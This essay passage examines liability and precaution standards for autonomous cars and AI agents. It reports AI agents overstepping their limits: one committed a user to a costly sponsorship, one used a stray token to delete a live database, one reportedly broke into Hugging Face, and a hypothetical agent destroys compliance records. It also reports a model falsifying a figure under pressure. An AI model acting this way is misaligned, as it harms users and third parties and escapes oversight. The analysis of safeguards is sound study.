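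Victims can also prevent accidents, but full compensation removes their financial reason to do so, as Shavell acknowledged in his 1980 paper. A defence of contributory negligence restores pedestrians' reason to cross the road carefully, but not to consider how often they cross it. Shavell proved that no liability rule of the usual kind can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The problem is probably modest for pedestrians, since few people would risk a broken leg because a company will pay for it. It is more serious for vehicle damage, where money can make up for most of the loss.

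### Whether the driving was acceptable

A regulator cannot tell from compensation payments whether a car should keep driving as it does. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses without any reported collision, so under strict liability the company would have owed nothing. It would still have had some reason to fix the fault, because it would have to pay if a car hit a child. But on the figures used earlier, a child's death would be so rare that a company could easily neglect the risk of having to pay for one. The school district wanted the cars to stop passing buses, and a promise to pay for injuries would not have met that demand.

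Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, suggest that the law might focus less on moral guilt and more on compensating people without proof of fault. They add that this solves only part of the problem, because courts also try to change harmful behaviour and sometimes to express disapproval of it. *Just Strict Liability* argues that strict liability can itself express a moral judgement. On this view, a company that replaces a human driver with software gives up the ability to show real care for other people, which is wrong even if the software is efficient and low-risk. But that judgement would apply equally to a car that stops for a school bus and one that drives past it, so it could not help a regulator tell them apart.

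Courts also face questions of care when they decide who caused a crash. Under Shavell's model, each vehicle is a cause if the collision would not have happened without it, so the stopped robotaxi helped to cause the drunk driver's crash. A court that found this absurd would need another way to identify the responsible vehicle, and the obvious way is to ask which of them was being driven properly. Wansley's rule avoids this question by relying on contact, but it would miss a robotaxi that braked for no reason and made the car behind swerve into a cyclist.

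A defence based on the victim's carelessness can also lead a court to examine how the car was driven. In Santa Monica, Waymo could argue that the girl was partly at fault for crossing outside the crosswalk, and her family could reply that nobody expects a nine-year-old to be as careful as an adult. To reduce her compensation by a percentage, a court would have to weigh her conduct against something on Waymo's side, most naturally the car's speed as it passed the queue.

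## Precaution as a standard for AI agents and their developers

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often by sending messages, changing files or spending money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Strict liability might settle who should bear that loss, but a company deciding whether to release the agent also needs a standard for its conduct. It could test how the underlying model answers moral dilemmas, or look at what stops the agent from committing its user to a large payment without asking.

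### Trolley cases for language models

Researchers have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models in large numbers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 scenarios each, varying the same nine factors as the original website. Takemoto estimated how strongly each factor affected a model's choices, then calculated the distance D between those nine results and the human ones. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, roughly according to

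D ∝ S^(−0.10),

where S is the model's size. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large.

Closeness to the website's visitors is a doubtful goal, since their preferences depended so much on how researchers asked. Some models' answers also depend on the wording of the question. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. When the prompt named the problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time, and most of its other answers were refusals or evasions. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. GPT-4o also answered yes every time when the prompt kept "Should I" but described the scenario instead of naming it, so the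 difference cannot be explained by the fact that an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

Even with the same prompt, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later. The two models that reason before answering were much more consistent on the trolley problem, answering yes 86% to 100% of the time. But on the footbridge version, which involves pushing a man to his death to save others, one of them answered yes between 2% and 71% of the time, depending on the wording. A developer that relied on a single prompt could therefore get almost any result.

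### What models answer and what they do

A consistent answer would still be of little use to a safety assessor unless it predicted behavior. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios, asking a model in one call what a person should do and in another what it would do in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for her job. A small open model, OLMo-3-7B, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when put in her place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

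Reblitz-Richardson then set aside scenarios where the model's judgement was unstable or where it showed no sign of temptation. In 19% of the remaining scenarios, the model mostly acted against its own judgement, compared with 10% in versions without the pressure. The difference is borderline statistically significant, though a more sensitive measure based on the probability of each option supports it. Two of the five models in the main comparison showed the gap. Meta and the research institute Ai2 had each trained one of the five from the same starting point, and only Meta's showed it.

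These models were small and chose from short menus, and reasoning before acting narrowed the gap, so agents that reason at length may do better. An earlier study by Strakhov, with the AI model Claude as co-author, found that 47.6% of 351 paired choices changed when models had to act through a tool instead of giving an opinion. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, that study did not measure how often the answers would have changed if the question had just been repeated. The evidence shows that a developer has to test conduct separately from stated answers, though it does not show that those answers are worthless.

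Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on ethical testing and found that they focused mainly on a different question, whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to real use, with simulated jobs in which the model must make a decision through a single tool call. In one, an engineer at a chemical spill asks the agent to enter a code, which its instructions forbid without a manager's approval.

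The researchers had to add time pressure to make that choice unavoidable. An agent sorting files or booking a hotel can nearly always stop to ask for advice, which a car doing 50 km/h towards a child has no time to do. Forced choices are therefore probably rarer for office agents than for cars, although an agent defending a network during an attack might face them. For most tasks, whether the agent stops when it should matters more than what it chooses in a dilemma.

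### Precautions for software agents

Developers can test an agent before release on copies of the systems it will use, including messy ones. If the agent makes no harmful deletions in 3,000 realistic trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful deletions is below about 1 in 1,000 tasks. But if customers run 100,000 such tasks a day, there could still be nearly 100 harmful deletions a day, so developers also need other precautions.

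One precaution is to limit what the agent can access. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, the agent was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, regardless of the model's values.

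Yao would also require confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences. If confirming a deletion takes ten seconds and replacing the lost files would take 200 hours, the check is worthwhile if it prevents such a loss more than once in 72,000 deletions. Confirming a file name change that takes ten seconds to undo would hardly ever be worthwhile. Too many requests can also make the important ones less effective, because people get used to approving them without reading.

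Yao notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before the agent runs certain commands or uses the network. This makes it hard for another developer to argue that approval steps are impractical, just as the tugs that already carried radios in *The T.J. Hooper* made it hard to argue that radios were. But these tools mainly guard against technical risks, and Yao wants similar checks on payments and on published claims about people.

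Monitoring limits the damage when other precautions fail, because a company can correct its agent promptly only if it knows what the agent has done. In July 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

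### An agent tidies a shared drive

Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to tidy the company's shared drive. The agent works with the employee's permissions, which cover the whole drive. It finds 4,000 files that nobody has opened for two years, treats them as clutter and permanently deletes them. The files are the compliance team's records. Somebody notices six weeks later, but the company keeps backups for only 30 days.

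| Untaken precaution | Who could have taken it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on drives that several teams share | Developer | Reveals that it mistakes old records for clutter |
| Show who owns the files and ask before deleting them | Developer | Gives the employee a chance to stop |
| Let the agent change only the sales team's files | Deploying firm | Prevents the deletion |
| Send an alert after any mass deletion | Deploying firm, using a feature the developer could supply | Allows recovery from the backup |
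| Say which folders to tidy | User | Probably keeps the agent out of the others |
| Fix the fault after an earlier complaint | Developer | Prevents a repetition |

Limiting the permissions is the best of these precautions because it imposes little burden and does not depend on anyone being attentive. The alert would have come too late to stop the deletion but in time to save the records. Similarly, the bargee in *Carroll Towing*, had he been aboard, could not have kept the barge from drifting but could have kept it afloat. The confirmation might have made no difference if the employee approved everything without reading. The developer could then dispute causation, but its argument would be weak if people had learned to click through its requests because they were constant.

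The employee has the best excuse, since "tidy the drive" does not ordinarily mean deleting another team's records. Yao would treat the deletion as the agent's choice of how to do the employee's task, and would compare the agent to an independent contractor. Responsibility then tends to fall on whoever gave the agent such wide powers without a check, here the developer, the firm or both. The employee would be more responsible if they had knowingly switched off the confirmations.

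If the agent had pursued a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The line between the two cases may be hard to draw, because an agent's records could make almost any deletion look like a step towards tidiness. Yao relies heavily on those records, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep them. Neither company could escape liability just by blaming the agent, at least in California, where the law AB 316 bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in its own right.

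A negligence claim may fail even if the carelessness is obvious. Choi explains that such a claim usually requires bodily harm or damage to property, and that courts often leave purely economic losses to contract law. The firm's claim against the developer could therefore depend on whether a court counts deleted files as damaged property, or on the terms of the software licence.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". He would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, such as defrauding a customer. That duty would not obviously cover a clumsy deletion. His alternative, a duty based on people's clear expectations of safety, fits that case better, since nobody expects a tidying tool to destroy another team's records.

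### Which standard of care

Lawyers also disagree about how much care a developer owes. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) examines whether courts should treat people who build AI models as professionals, like doctors. Unlike the ordinary standard of care, the malpractice standard defers to the customs of the field, and a professional can meet it by following a respected minority approach. Choi thinks this deference makes sense for work that depends on judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides an essential service.

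In 2024 he doubted that AI was essential yet, so he favoured strict liability for the time being. After that, he would apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and ordinary care where they agree. His essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* leans towards the malpractice standard for now, but adds that some practices are so plainly unacceptable that a court could condemn them without expert help.

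Different parts of the shared-drive case suit different standards. Experts may reasonably disagree about how to train a model to recognise clutter, and Choi finds that AI developers exercise much of their discretion in choosing learning methods and preparing data. But restricting access and keeping backups are ordinary practices in any office with computers. A developer should not be able to excuse giving an agent unlimited permission to delete files by pointing to engineers who prefer agents to work without interruption.

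Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), go further and argue that no single rule will suit every use of AI. Depending on the setting, they would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules written by legislatures. They also think courts often do not need to understand how a model reached its decision, because they can judge the defendant's conduct or the product's design. In the shared drive case, for example, a court could examine the permissions without looking inside the model. With several possible rules, however, parties may fight over which one applies, especially when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third runs it.

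Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main rule because it covers more situations. Product liability generally requires a product that somebody has sold or distributed, so it might not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still using it internally. He would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, as Casey suggested for robot crashes. Proof that the agent deleted another team's records might then be enough to get the case to a jury.

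The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work many courts follow, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Geistfeld, who proposed the twice-as-safe test for cars, leads it. The institute decided to write principles that recommend rules because there was too little case law to restate. The principles may help courts choose between these positions, but courts will not have to follow them.

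### When care cannot remove the risk

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Negligence law has never required anyone to eliminate risk, but it leaves victims to bear the losses that occur despite reasonable care. Third parties may have had no say in the decision to use the agent.

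Porcaro would therefore treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, the category of activity for which American courts impose strict liability. That label fits tests of an agent's hacking ability better than file management, because office agents are becoming too common to count as ultrahazardous.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could keep useful systems off the market. Suppose a model that finds security flaws would earn its developer $1 million and give the public another $10 million of benefit that the developer could not charge for, but would cause $2 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by releasing it, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, the developer would release it, for a net gain of $9 million, but the victims would bear the $2 million of harm. A public fund could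 compensate them without discouraging the release. The argument is much weaker when the developer captures most of the benefit.

### Duties before any harm

Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks that tort law needs regulation alongside it, whichever liability rule courts adopt. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence against itself, so the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from looking. This is a serious problem because the public depends on a few companies for much of what it knows about the most advanced models. Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $5 billion of damage or $50 billion. If it already faces a claim larger than its worth, it may even take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

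Three American states have passed laws that require some precautions. The first, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt.

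New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

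Under published frameworks, each company largely sets its own standard and could set it low. These audits address that weakness, because an auditor can at least check whether the company has done what it promised. After an injury, a claimant could also use the framework as evidence of a precaution that the company itself thought necessary.

None of the three laws would do much about the shared drive. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Precaution against everyday mistakes by agents still depends mainly on contracts, ordinary liability and the care companies choose to take.

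### Risks without a track record

The main objection to a precaution standard is that it needs information nobody has about new or catastrophic risks. Traffic engineers can estimate how often pedestrians step into a road, but there is no comparable record of agents helping to cause a disaster. Industry custom offers little help when the industry is only a few years old. For most of what agents do, courts also don't yet have the data to calculate the combined injury rate that Diamantis's rule requires.

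Suppose a developer could delay a release for further testing at a cost of $100 million, and the disaster it fears would kill 1,000 people. At the official value of a life, the loss would be $13.7 billion, so the Hand formula requires the delay if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 137. If one expert estimates the reduction at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 10,000, the formula requires the delay under the first estimate but not the second, and a court would have no past disasters to help it choose between them.

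The organisation Fathom adds that the judges and juries who set the standard are not experts, and that the technology may have changed so much by the time a case ends that developers can learn little from the verdict about what to do next. The harm may also have happened in a way nobody foresaw, though *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* agrees with Choi and Rane that this should not excuse the developer.

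The objection is strongest against expensive precautions. In the same example, a $1 million safeguard would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 13,700, which it would on either expert's estimate. Limited permissions, good records and an alert when an agent does something unusual are often cheap enough to pass this test. Some research into the risk is often worthwhile too, because narrowing the range between the two experts' estimates would help a developer judge whether the delay is worth $100 million. Until somebody does that research, the Hand formula cannot settle whether to delay, and a legislature or regulator that requires a delay will be choosing how much unmeasured risk the public should accept.
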